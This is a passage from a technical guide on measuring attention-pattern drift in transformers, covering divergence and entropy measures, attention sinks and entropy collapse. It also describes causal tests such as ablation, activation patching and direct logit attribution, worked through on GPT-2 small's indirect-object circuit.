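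For small changes there is a useful approximation. If $\Delta s_j$ is the change in the score of token $j$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta s)$$

The variance is computed using the reference pattern as the token probabilities, so an error in a token's score matters little if the head gives that token little attention. A shift that is the same for every token has zero variance, consistent with the earlier finding that such a shift doesn't affect the softmax. In the three-token example, where the score of "cat" rose by 0.5, the approximation gives 0.023 nats and the exact value is 0.025.

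KL divergence on attention patterns does not detect errors in the value vectors. *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (D'Alberto, 2026) makes this point about compressing the keys and values that a model stores while generating text. The paper is a set of single-author notes, and its experiments use simulated vectors rather than a running language model.

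Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each pattern with the average of the two, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever model comes first. It never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats, which it reaches when the patterns have no token in common. Unlike KL divergence, it therefore stays finite when a token's attention drops to zero in only one model. This makes it safer for averaging over many heads, where a few very large KL values could dominate. For small changes it is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so the two need different thresholds. It is also prone to the cancellation errors described in the previous section.

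Cosine similarity treats the two patterns as vectors and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(p, q) = \frac{\sum_j p_j q_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is simple and bounded, but the largest entries dominate it. Suppose the attention weights of a head with a strong sink change from (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) to (0.90, 0.01, 0.09). The cosine similarity is 0.99, which suggests almost no change, even though the weights on the two non-sink tokens have swapped. Without the sink, the similarity is 0.22.

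Top-five recall is the fraction of the reference model's five most attended tokens that are also among the changed model's top five. It is easy to explain to readers unfamiliar with divergences, but it ignores the order of the five tokens and how much attention each gets. In the swapped example, recall of the top two tokens is 1 because the same two tokens still get the most attention. With only five visible tokens, top-five recall is always 1, so the table uses only the top token. In long texts, the fifth and sixth tokens may be nearly tied, and numerical noise can then reverse their order.

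D'Alberto found that recall and KL divergence were closely related in the simulations. With four bits per number and heavy-tailed keys, recall fell as divergence rose, along the same curve for three quantization schemes. This is a reason not to treat the two measures as independent evidence, though the relation may differ in a real model's attention heads.

### Sinks, token classes and distance

Sink mass is the share of attention that goes to the sink tokens. For a position $i$ and a set of sink tokens $S$, it is

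$$s_i = \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}$$

The average should leave out the sink tokens' own rows. If the first token in the five-token example is the sink, its mass falls from 0.60 to 0.20 in the swapped pattern and to 0.40 in the spread-out one.

KL divergence splits exactly into a part from the change in sink mass and a part from all other changes. Write $s$ and $s'$ for the sink mass in the two models and, for a single sink token, $\tilde p$ and $\tilde q$ for the remaining patterns rescaled to sum to one:

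$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = s \log\frac{s}{s'} + (1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-s'} + (1-s)\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, \tilde q)$$

The change in sink mass accounts for 0.382 of the 0.439 nats for the swapped pattern and 0.081 of the 0.150 nats for the spread-out pattern. A strong sink also makes movement elsewhere harder to see, because the factor $1-s$ scales down the divergence over the other tokens. In the example with 90% on the sink, the full divergence is 0.176 nats, but the divergence over the other two tokens is 1.758 nats, ten times as much.

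The sink may not be where the analyst expects it. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) created sinks at ordinary tokens in the middle of a text in Llama-3, by preventing the token from reading earlier ones. In another experiment on the 8-billion-parameter version, the researchers multiplied the variance of a token's representation by 30, and later tokens attended to it more. A simple safeguard is to compute the average attention that every token receives from later positions, in both models:

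$$c_j = \frac{1}{n-j} \sum_{i > j} a_{ij}$$

A new peak in $c_j$ in the changed model would reveal a sink that a measurement at the first token would miss.

The sink-mass formula works for any set of tokens, such as digits, negations or the user's instructions. If the second and third tokens in the example are digits, the head gives them 0.30 of its attention in the reference model, 0.70 after the swap and 0.30 after spreading out. In the last case, the class total stays the same although every probability has changed. Unlike entropy, the class total can show whether attention to a particular kind of content has changed, provided the analyst chooses the class before seeing the results. When the texts differ, it also helps to divide the total by the class's share of the visible tokens, because a head that spreads its attention evenly gives more to a class that occurs more often.

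None of these measures depends on how far attention has moved. Earth mover's distance does. For one row, it is the amount of attention moved multiplied by the number of positions it travels:

$$\mathrm{EMD}(p, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \Big| \sum_{j \le k} (p_j - q_j) \Big|$$

The swap moves 0.40 of the attention by one position, so the earth mover's distance is 0.40. If the token with 0.20 were last in the row instead of second, the distance would be 1.60, but the KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence and cosine similarity would stay the same. Fasina, Pohle and colleagues (2025) use a more elaborate version of this distance to compare whole attention matrices in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Organized Attention*. They group similar queries and similar keys into trees, average the difference between two heads within blocks of various sizes, and take a weighted sum of the results. They used this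 method to map similarities among the heads of one language model and one image model. The same calculation could compare a head before and after an intervention.

### Diversity between heads, and rollout across layers

Heads in a layer can become more alike or more different even if their average entropy stays the same. One way to measure this is to compare the entropy of the heads' average pattern with the average of their separate entropies. For $K$ heads with patterns $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(K)}$,

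$$D = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{h} a^{(h)}\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{h} H\big(a^{(h)}\big)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between $K$ heads is the entropy of their averaged pattern minus the average of their entropies. It is zero when all the heads have the same pattern and is at most $\log K$. If one head has the reference pattern and another has the swapped pattern, their average entropy is 1.158 nats and the entropy of their averaged pattern is 1.263 nats, so the divergence between them is 0.105 nats.

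*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports the two entropies separately for an image model, DINOv2. After the researchers added training objectives for specialisation, individual heads had lower entropy, but the entropy of their average remained high. Each head concentrated on a smaller region, while together the heads still covered much of the image. Neither entropy alone would have shown whether the heads all attended to the same place. However, the diversity measure cannot detect when two heads exchange patterns or all heads move together to other tokens, because its value stays the same.

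Attention rollout estimates how much a position draws on each input token through several layers. It averages the heads of layer $l$ into one matrix $A_l$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)\,R_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

In the three-token example from the first section, "sat" puts 0.665 of its attention on "the", which becomes 0.333 after mixing with the identity. If a second layer has the same patterns, the rollout weights for "sat" are 0.552 on "the", 0.151 on "cat" and 0.297 on itself.

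The first token's share of the rollout grows with each layer because that token can attend only to itself. A strong sink makes this growth fast. If every position gave the start token 80% of its attention in every layer, close to what Barbero and colleagues measured in Llama 405B, more than 99% of the rollout would point to that token after ten layers. Two models could then have nearly identical rollouts even if their heads attended very differently. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs, and because it averages the heads, two heads in the same layer can swap attention patterns without changing it. It is better suited to giving a rough picture of a shallow model or an image model than to checking a deep language model for changes in attention.

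### Averaging traps

Some studies average attention across heads before computing entropy, as *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) does to choose layers. The resulting entropy rises when individual heads spread their attention more widely, but also when heads focus on different tokens. For example, two heads that each put all their attention on one token have zero entropy, but if the tokens differ, the entropy of their averaged attention is 0.693 nats. Readers comparing entropies from two papers therefore need to know whether each paper averaged the heads before or after computing entropy.

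Averaging over layers cancels opposite changes, just as averaging over heads does. In all 48 main runs of Xia's forgetting study, the combined change in the last six layers had the same sign as the overall change, but the combined change in the first six layers had that sign in only 27. In the other runs, the overall average mixed changes in opposite directions. Averaging absolute changes prevents this cancellation, but numerical noise alone makes the result positive, so this measure needs its own noise floor.

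Averaging entropy across heads and then converting it to a number of tokens gives a different result from converting each head's entropy first. Suppose one head has an entropy of 0 nats and another has 4. Their average is 2 nats, which converts to $e^2$, or about 7.4 tokens. But their effective supports are 1 and 54.6 tokens, which average 27.8. Neither average is close to either head's effective support. A report that gives effective support should convert each entropy first and preferably show the median or the whole distribution.

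Each doubling of the context length raises the maximum attention entropy by 0.693 nats. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026), attention entropy increased over time in all four models tested, by between 0.284 and 0.715. Part of this rise could come from the growing number of tokens in the context. The entropy of the next-token probabilities fell in two of the models, so attention entropy is a poor measure of how uncertain a model is about its answer.

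Normalizing by $\log n$ does not fully solve the length problem. A head that always divides its attention equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08 nats whether the text has 100 tokens or 1,000. Its normalized entropy is 0.45 in the shorter text and 0.30 in the longer one, so the head appears more focused in the longer text even though it hasn't changed. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) used two other controls. It computed entropy over only the most attended tokens, which reduces the influence of the many tokens that get little attention, and it compared fixed positions. The position-by-position comparison from the previous section avoids the problem, unless someone pools texts of different lengths or compares separate probe sets.

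### Why entropy levels differ between architectures

The same entropy can mean different things in two architectures. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) compared models whose attention covers the whole prompt with models whose measured attention covers only the test region. The maximum entropy is the logarithm of the length covered, which differs between the two groups, so the researchers reported raw values and warned that the maximums differ. They also noted that low entropy neither identifies what a model attends to nor implies better performance.

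Tokenizers cause a similar problem. If one model's tokenizer keeps words whole and another's splits each word in two, a head in the second model that attends equally to both halves will have 0.693 nats more entropy, even if it attends to the same words.

In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) mapped the normalized entropy of attention in Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. They gave each model 100 inputs from each of 11 tasks, including mathematics, code and long documents, and measured the entropy of the final token's attention. The average entropy per layer followed a similar pattern in all three models, falling sharply in the early layers, rising and then declining in the middle, and rising again before a final drop. The maps of individual heads were very similar for the two Qwen models but different for Llama.

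Chen and colleagues attribute the match to architecture, because both Qwen models have 28 layers of 16 heads, while the Llama model has 16 layers of 32. These three models can't establish this, because the two Qwen models also belong to the same family. A network's shape also doesn't determine whether the high-entropy head in a layer is number 3 or number 7, so the match in head numbers suggests that something else, perhaps a shared training history, contributes to the resemblance.

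To learn which architecture tolerates quantization better, researchers should compare each quantized model with its own reference, then compare the changes. An entropy of 0.3 in a Qwen head is not a useful benchmark for a Llama head, and head 5 of layer 10 in one model has no natural counterpart in the other. Equal changes in entropy may still affect the two models' outputs differently.

### Entropy collapse in training

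Attention entropy became a common diagnostic through research on failed training runs. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked it during training and found that very low entropy, which they named entropy collapse, accompanied oscillating or diverging loss in models for images, speech and translation. When they doubled the default learning rate of an image model, the attention entropy in every layer fell to near zero and training diverged.

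To test whether concentrated attention could cause the instability, researchers multiplied an image model's attention scores by ten during training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, attention entropy dropped to near zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50, the same change reduced entropy less and the model recovered, though it was less accurate than a model trained without the change.

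They also proved a lower bound on entropy for a row over $T$ tokens. Let $\sigma$ be the largest singular value of $W_K W_Q^\top$ multiplied by that of $XX^\top$, where the rows of $X$ are the token representations. With $\beta = e^{-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}}$,

$$H(a) \ge \log\big(1 + (T-1)\beta\big) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1 + (T-1)\beta}$$

For 1,000 tokens, the lower bound on entropy is 6.40 nats at $\sigma = 5$, 0.48 at $\sigma = 10$ and 0.00004 at $\sigma = 20$. So modest growth in the query and key matrices removes any guarantee that attention stays spread out. Actual entropy can be far above the bound, so attention won't necessarily collapse. Zhai and colleagues' remedy, σReparam, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies it by a learned number. In one image experiment, seven of eight training settings diverged without σReparam and all eight converged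 with it.

Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, trace entropy collapse to the softmax, whose output is highly sensitive to the variance of the scores. As attention concentrates on one token, the norm of the probability matrix grows, which they say makes gradients explode. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, show theoretically how poor starting weights can lead to either entropy collapse or rank collapse, in which all tokens end up with similar representations.

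Low entropy can also be harmless. Qi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup*, observed near-zero entropy in training runs that crashed and in one that proceeded normally. In the normal run, each token attended almost entirely to itself, so the attention matrix was close to the identity and had high rank. In the crashed runs, the matrix was sparse and low-rank. Because entropy is near zero in both cases, telling them apart requires another measure, such as rank. But low rank doesn't always indicate a failure either. A head that sends every position to the attention sink also has a sparse, low-rank matrix, and working language models contain many heads that come close to doing this.

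A fall in entropy can be a sign of learning. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), a one-layer model with eight heads learned a mathematical task in sudden steps. As its error on one part of the task dropped to zero, entropy fell in the two heads that had learned the relevant pattern. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) found low entropy in some layers of both ordinary transformers and its improved design, so the improvement did not come from raising entropy.

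Developers of large models now often track the largest attention score instead, which takes less compute. The fused kernel already keeps the maximum of each row, as *Motif 3* (2026) explains, so recording it adds almost no work. Every ten training steps, the Motif 3 team scaled down the query and key matrices of any head whose largest score exceeded 100, or 200 in a later stage with long texts. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes why each head needs its own check. A few heads still developed huge scores when queries and keys were normalized across a whole layer, but normalizing each head separately prevented this.

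A fixed threshold for the largest attention score would be misleading on a finished model. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that scores in the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already reach about 4,800, and that 26 to 28 heads exceed 100. These are attention-sink heads in a model that works normally. The largest score can also rise without any change in the attention pattern if all the other scores in the row rise by the same amount. After compression or fine-tuning, the largest score and the entropy are meaningful only relative to the reference model.

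### Matching the measure to the question

Storing entropy, Jensen-Shannon divergence and sink mass for every head and position is enough for most checks. The other measures are worth adding when they are needed to answer the question.

| Question | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|
| Has this head's pattern changed at all? | Jensen-Shannon divergence, against the noise floor |
| Has the head become more or less focused? | Signed change in entropy at matching positions |
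| Does it read from other tokens while staying equally focused? | Change in entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence |
| Does it still read from the tokens that mattered most in the reference model? | Top-five recall, with KL divergence if the amounts matter |
| Has attention moved into or out of the sink? | Sink mass, with Jensen-Shannon divergence over the remaining tokens |
| Does the head attend less to digits, negations or another kind of token? | Total attention to that class |
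| Has attention moved to a neighbouring token or a distant one? | Earth mover's distance |
| Have the heads in a layer become more alike? | Average entropy per head and entropy of the averaged pattern |
| Do two architectures respond differently to the same intervention? | Jensen-Shannon divergence of each changed model from its own reference, against its own noise floor |
| Has the flow of information through several layers changed? | No pattern measure is sufficient; rollout gives a first indication and activation patching can test it |

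## Testing whether a changed pattern affects the output

A head's attention pattern affects the rest of the network only through the head's output, which is the attention-weighted sum of value vectors. The effect of a changed pattern therefore depends on what those vectors contain.

### How far the head's output can move

Write $u_j = v_j W_O$ for the vector that the head would add to the residual stream if it gave token $j$ all its attention. The head's output at one position is $o = \sum_j a_j u_j$. If an intervention changes the pattern from $a$ to $a'$ and leaves the values alone, the output changes by

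$$\Delta o = \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\, u_j$$

A sum of vectors can't be longer than their lengths added together, so

$$\|\Delta o\| \;\le\; \sum_j |a'_j - a_j|\,\|u_j\| \;\le\; \Big(\sum_j |a'_j - a_j|\Big) \max_j \|u_j\|$$

The output changes by at most the summed absolute change in attention times the length of the longest value vector $u_j$. Ding and colleagues use this bound to explain why they keep the product of probabilities and values in 16 bits. In 4-bit storage, the largest probability in each block sets the block's scale, so smaller ones can round to zero.

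A low bound guarantees that the head's output has barely changed. A high bound is much less informative, as two cases with two tokens each show:

| | Large shift | Small shift |
|---|---|---|
| Attention before | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.99, 0.01) |
| Attention after | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.95, 0.05) |
| Vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$ | (1, 0) and (1, 0.05) | (0.1, 0) and (0, 10) |
| Output before | (1, 0.005) | (0.099, 0.100) |
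| Output after | (1, 0.045) | (0.095, 0.500) |
| Length of the change | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Upper bound | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.758 | 0.025 |

The large shift moves 80% of the attention between two tokens with almost the same vector, so the output changes by only 4% of its length. When the small shift moves 4% of the attention to a token with a much larger vector, the change is nearly three times as long as the original output. KL divergence is about 70 times higher for the large shift, even though it changes the output less.

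A tighter bound uses the fact that both patterns sum to one, so attention gained by some tokens must come from others. The amount that moves is half the summed absolute change, and its effect depends on how far apart the vectors are:

$$\|\Delta o\| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |a'_j - a_j| \;\max_{j,k} \|u_j - u_k\|$$

This is exact for two tokens, but it can fail if a kernel rounds the probabilities without rescaling them, because the row may then no longer sum to one.

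When the values change as well, the output change splits into a part from the pattern and a part from the values:

$$\Delta o = \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\, u_j + \sum_j a'_j\,(u'_j - u_j)$$

It helps to report the length of each part relative to both the head's original output and the residual stream. If a head's original output is very small, a change can be large relative to that output but negligible relative to the residual stream.

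### Weighting attention by value norm

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a token's contribution be measured as $\|a_j u_j\|$, its attention multiplied by the length of its vector. We can apply this measure to the worked example from the first section, leaving out the output matrix. "The" receives 66.5% of the attention from "sat" but makes up 14% of the summed contributions, while "cat" rises from 24.5% to 73%.

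Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had found that many heads attend strongly to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but that changing the strength of this attention did not affect BERT's predictions. They found that the separator contributed little, because heads that attended to it more tended to give it shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors, but not less attention.

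Value-weighted attention is useful when drift involves a sink. If a head's sink mass falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the total attention on all other tokens doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, and so does their contribution to the output if they keep their relative shares and values. But the measure ignores direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions both score highly even if they cancel in the sum. Comparing the head's full output vectors avoids this problem, but doesn't show which token caused the change.

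### Does attention explain predictions?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the once-common view that attention indicates which words led a model to its prediction. Across a variety of language tasks, they found that learned attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based importance, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. They also found very different attention distributions that gave equivalent predictions. As *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) notes, these experiments used simple recurrent networks with an attention mechanism, so the results don't automatically apply to transformers with many heads and layers.

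Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the search for alternative distributions detached the attention scores from the parameters that compute them. A researcher may insert a pattern by hand that training would never produce. They also argued that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, since attention can offer one account of a prediction without being the only one. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the alternative distributions performed less reliably than the learned ones.

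Kobayashi and colleagues later showed for BERT that attention probabilities alone don't measure how much each token contributes. The wider question of whether attention explains a model's output still has no single answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a 2022 review which argues that the usefulness of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reached a negative conclusion from experiments with people, but it tested whether attention helped them understand a model, not whether it affected the output. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions another response, which is to ask why attention is needed for this purpose when methods designed to measure the importance of inputs already exist.

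Different attention distributions can produce the same prediction, so a change in attention after quantization, pruning or fine-tuning doesn't show that the model's predictions changed, nor does stable attention show that they stayed the same. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models that had been told not to use a particular word. Where most failures occurred, the forbidden word received 0.011 of the attention when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so a few decisive heads could still have differed.

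Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to artificial patterns is weaker when the changed model computes the new pattern with its own parameters. But it applies again when a test inserts that pattern into another model, as some of those below do.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

In a causal test, researchers replace something inside the network and measure how the output changes. The test is easiest to follow on a task for which they already know which heads matter. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John".

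The model's score was the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object ("Mary") minus the logit of the subject ("John"). A logit is the number the model gives each possible next token before the final softmax. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Other studies report lower scores for the same model. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* reports an accuracy of 94.8% and a logit difference of 2.94 on its own 300 sentences, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80%. Scores can depend on both the sentences and the scoring rule, so published scores are no substitute for running the reference model. For example, requiring "Mary" to score higher than every other token is a stricter test than requiring it to score higher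 than "John".

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that does most of this task. The heads find the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the remaining name:

| Type of head | Reads at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | The token after the first "John" | The first "John" | Records which name came just before |
| Duplicate token | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
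| Induction | The second "John" | The token after the first "John" | Sends the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | The last token | The second "John" | Makes the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | The last token | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | The last token | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | The last token | Varies | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

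The three name movers gave the indirect object an average of 0.59 of their attention. The more attention they gave a name, the more strongly they wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Attention is therefore a good guide to what these heads do, which the researchers confirmed by also examining the heads' outputs. The two negative name movers also attend to names but write in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being overconfident when it is wrong.

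When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the model retained 87% of its logit difference. They also searched for groups of circuit heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, the two logit differences were 3.09 apart, so other heads must contribute. The analysis left the MLPs intact, and removing all of them after the first layer made the model unable to do the task. The circuit is a useful but incomplete guide for checking changed versions of GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, some heads with a direct effect on the answer did not attend to either name.

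### Ablating a head

Ablation replaces a head's output with a constant and measures the fall in logit difference. A large fall shows that the model normally relies on the head for these prompts.

The simplest constant to substitute for a head's output is zero, but later layers may depend on the head's usual output, so zeroing it can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and switched to averages. For each sentence template, they averaged each head's output over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "Alice and Bob … Carol". The average keeps the information that the head writes some name at this point but removes which name it is. Averages also tend to keep activations closer to their normal range than zeros do.

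Ablation can make an important head look unimportant if other heads compensate. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight backup heads then had the strongest direct effect on the answer. Four had already behaved much like name movers, while the others had attended to both names or mainly to the subject. The researchers suspect the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, but they did not test this.

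Compensation is usually partial. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites work in which backup components replaced about 70% of a lost contribution, and argues that the remaining 30% is usually still visible. The 5% fall in GPT-2 small shows that the remaining effect can be much smaller. Ablating the suspected backups together with the main heads is a better test of whether the model needs the function those heads perform.

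Removing negative heads raises the logit difference, so a model that has lost both a name mover and a negative name mover can have a nearly normal score.

One can compare two models by ablating the same head in each. If removing a name mover head lowers the logit difference by 1.5 in the reference model and 0.2 in the changed model, the changed model relies on that head less. The changed model may have stopped using the head, or it may have a stronger backup. Direct logit attribution, described below, can help distinguish these cases.

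### Activation patching within one model

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the same model computes for a different prompt. It requires three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and save its activations. Here, the clean prompt ends with "John gave a drink to" and the answer is "Mary".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the answer "John".
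3. Run the corrupted prompt again, replacing one head's output with the saved one.

The result is easiest to read as the share of the lost logit difference that the patch restores:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

All three differences are "Mary" minus "John". If the difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −1.4 in the patched run, the effect is 0.3.

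This direction, called denoising, tests whether the saved activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one, and tests whether the original activation was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the answer requires two heads together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one has no effect. If either head is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, even though the model can also tolerate having one corrupted. A patch may leave the output unchanged because the activation carries only half of the information the model needs, so *PatchLens* (2026) goes too far in concluding that the relevant information was elsewhere.

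A positive result applies only to the difference between the two prompts. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched every head in GPT-2 small over 500 prompts. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary" and measured logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. They found all three name movers with almost every variant of the method when they changed the first two names instead.

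The choice of metric also affects which heads the test detects. In the same experiments, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03 on the corrupted prompts, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Measuring probability therefore revealed only one of the two negative name movers, while measuring logit difference revealed both. However, a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can appear to improve the logit difference by lowering the logit of the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately.

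Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its token embeddings, which can push activations outside their normal range. Zhang and Nanda found that after adding noise, the name movers put 0.26 of their attention on the indirect object and 0.21 on the subject, compared with 0.58 on the indirect object in the clean run. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered the full logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after random noise. Using an ordinary sentence as the corrupted prompt avoids this problem.

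### Patching between the reference and changed models

One can test an intervention directly by running both models on the same prompt and copying an activation from one to the other. Zhou and colleagues did this with quantized models, copying whole residual-stream states rather than the outputs of single heads.

Copying an activation from the reference model into the changed model tests whether it can repair the output. If the correct answer returns, the copied activation is sufficient to restore it, and the later layers can still use it. Copying in the other direction tests whether the changed activation is enough to make the otherwise intact reference model answer incorrectly.

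Neither result identifies the head whose weights caused the problem. A name mover's output in the reference model depends on undamaged S-inhibition heads in earlier layers. Copying that output into the changed model can restore "Mary" even if the changed model's name movers are intact and its S-inhibition heads are damaged.

To test the attention pattern itself, one can copy only the pattern and let the receiving model use its own values. There are four combinations for each head:

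| Pattern from | Values from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model | Changed model | Ordinary output of the changed model |
| Reference model | Changed model | Effect of restoring the pattern |
| Changed model | Reference model | Effect of restoring the values |
| Reference model | Reference model | Effect of restoring the whole head |

The rest of the network stays the same in every row. If restoring the pattern brings back most of the logit difference, the drift in the pattern matters for this task. If restoring the pattern has no effect but restoring the values does so, the problem lies in the information the head carries from each token.

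The method assumes that both models represent information in the same way. Fine-tuning may change the direction in the residual stream that represents a name, so a later layer may be unable to use an activation from the reference model. A repair could therefore fail because of this mismatch rather than a broken pathway. Patterns are less vulnerable because they refer to token positions, which are the same in both models. However, a pattern from one model combined with values from the other may never occur in either, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies again.

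One control is to copy an activation from the changed model into itself, which should have no effect beyond numerical noise. Another is to copy in a reference activation from an unrelated prompt with the same layout, which shows how much of an apparent repair comes merely from disturbing the network.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching lets a new activation affect every later component. Path patching limits its effect to a chosen route, such as from one head straight to the logits or to the queries of one later head. The attention heads in between keep their original outputs, and the test measures how much the logit difference changes.

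Wang and colleagues used this method to trace the circuit backwards, taking replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. They first sent each head's replacement directly to the logits. This identified the three name movers, which lowered the logit difference when replaced, and the two negative name movers, which raised it. They then sent replacements only to the name movers' queries. Four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads, had a large effect, and patching them together moved the name movers' attention away from "Mary" and towards the first "John".

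In a before-and-after comparison, path patching can show whether a head whose attention has changed affects the answer through another head. If a name mover head in the changed model wrongly attends to "John", restoring the S-inhibition heads' original contribution to its queries tests whether the error began in those heads.

A result, whether positive or negative, applies only to the route tested, and there are far too many routes to test them all. In Wang and colleagues' version, even a "direct" route passes through the MLPs, so the measured effect may include the MLPs' processing. Fixing the other heads also creates combinations of activations that the model wouldn't normally produce.

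### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution replaces nothing. It takes a head's output at the last token and calculates how much that output adds to the logit difference. If $w_{\text{Mary}}$ and $w_{\text{John}}$ are the vectors that the final matrix uses to compute the two logits, and $\sigma$ is the divisor in the final layer normalization, then

$$\text{contribution of head } h = \frac{o_h \cdot (w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}})}{\sigma}$$

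In GPT-2, the normalization also subtracts each vector's average from its entries before this step. A positive contribution means that the head pushes the answer towards "Mary". One run gives every head's contribution, so the method takes much less compute than patching each head in turn. It can also reveal a backup head in the changed model, whose contribution will be higher than in the original model while a name mover's is lower.

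The calculation misses indirect effects. An S-inhibition head can contribute little directly and still be essential, because it mainly changes what the name mover heads attend to. A later component can also cancel a contribution that looks large.

The divisor $\sigma$ depends on the whole residual stream, so it may differ between the two models. If it falls from 10 to 8, every head's contribution grows by 25% even if no head's output has changed. Calculating the contributions twice, once with each model's own divisor and once with the reference model's divisor for both, separates this effect from changes in the heads' outputs.

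### An order of work

Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 500 prompts takes 72,000 runs. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would need 512,000. It is more practical to screen every head with cheap measures and save the causal tests for a shortlist:

1. **Screen every head.** Alongside entropy, Jensen-Shannon divergence and sink mass, record the change in the head's output, and compare each with the noise floor.

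2. **Choose the heads that moved most.** Rank them by output change as well as by attention drift, since the two can give very different orders. Include a few heads that barely moved as controls.

3. **Add the heads known to matter, even if they moved little.** A small shift towards a token with a large value vector can have a strong effect, and averages can hide a head that attends to the wrong token. In one pruned GPT-2 model, for example, overall attention entropy rose only slightly while the name movers attended to the wrong name. If no one has mapped a circuit for the behaviour, activation patching on the reference model can identify important heads. This has to happen only once for each reference model and behaviour.

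4. **Calculate direct logit attribution in both models.** Look for contributions that have shrunk, changed sign or moved to a backup head.

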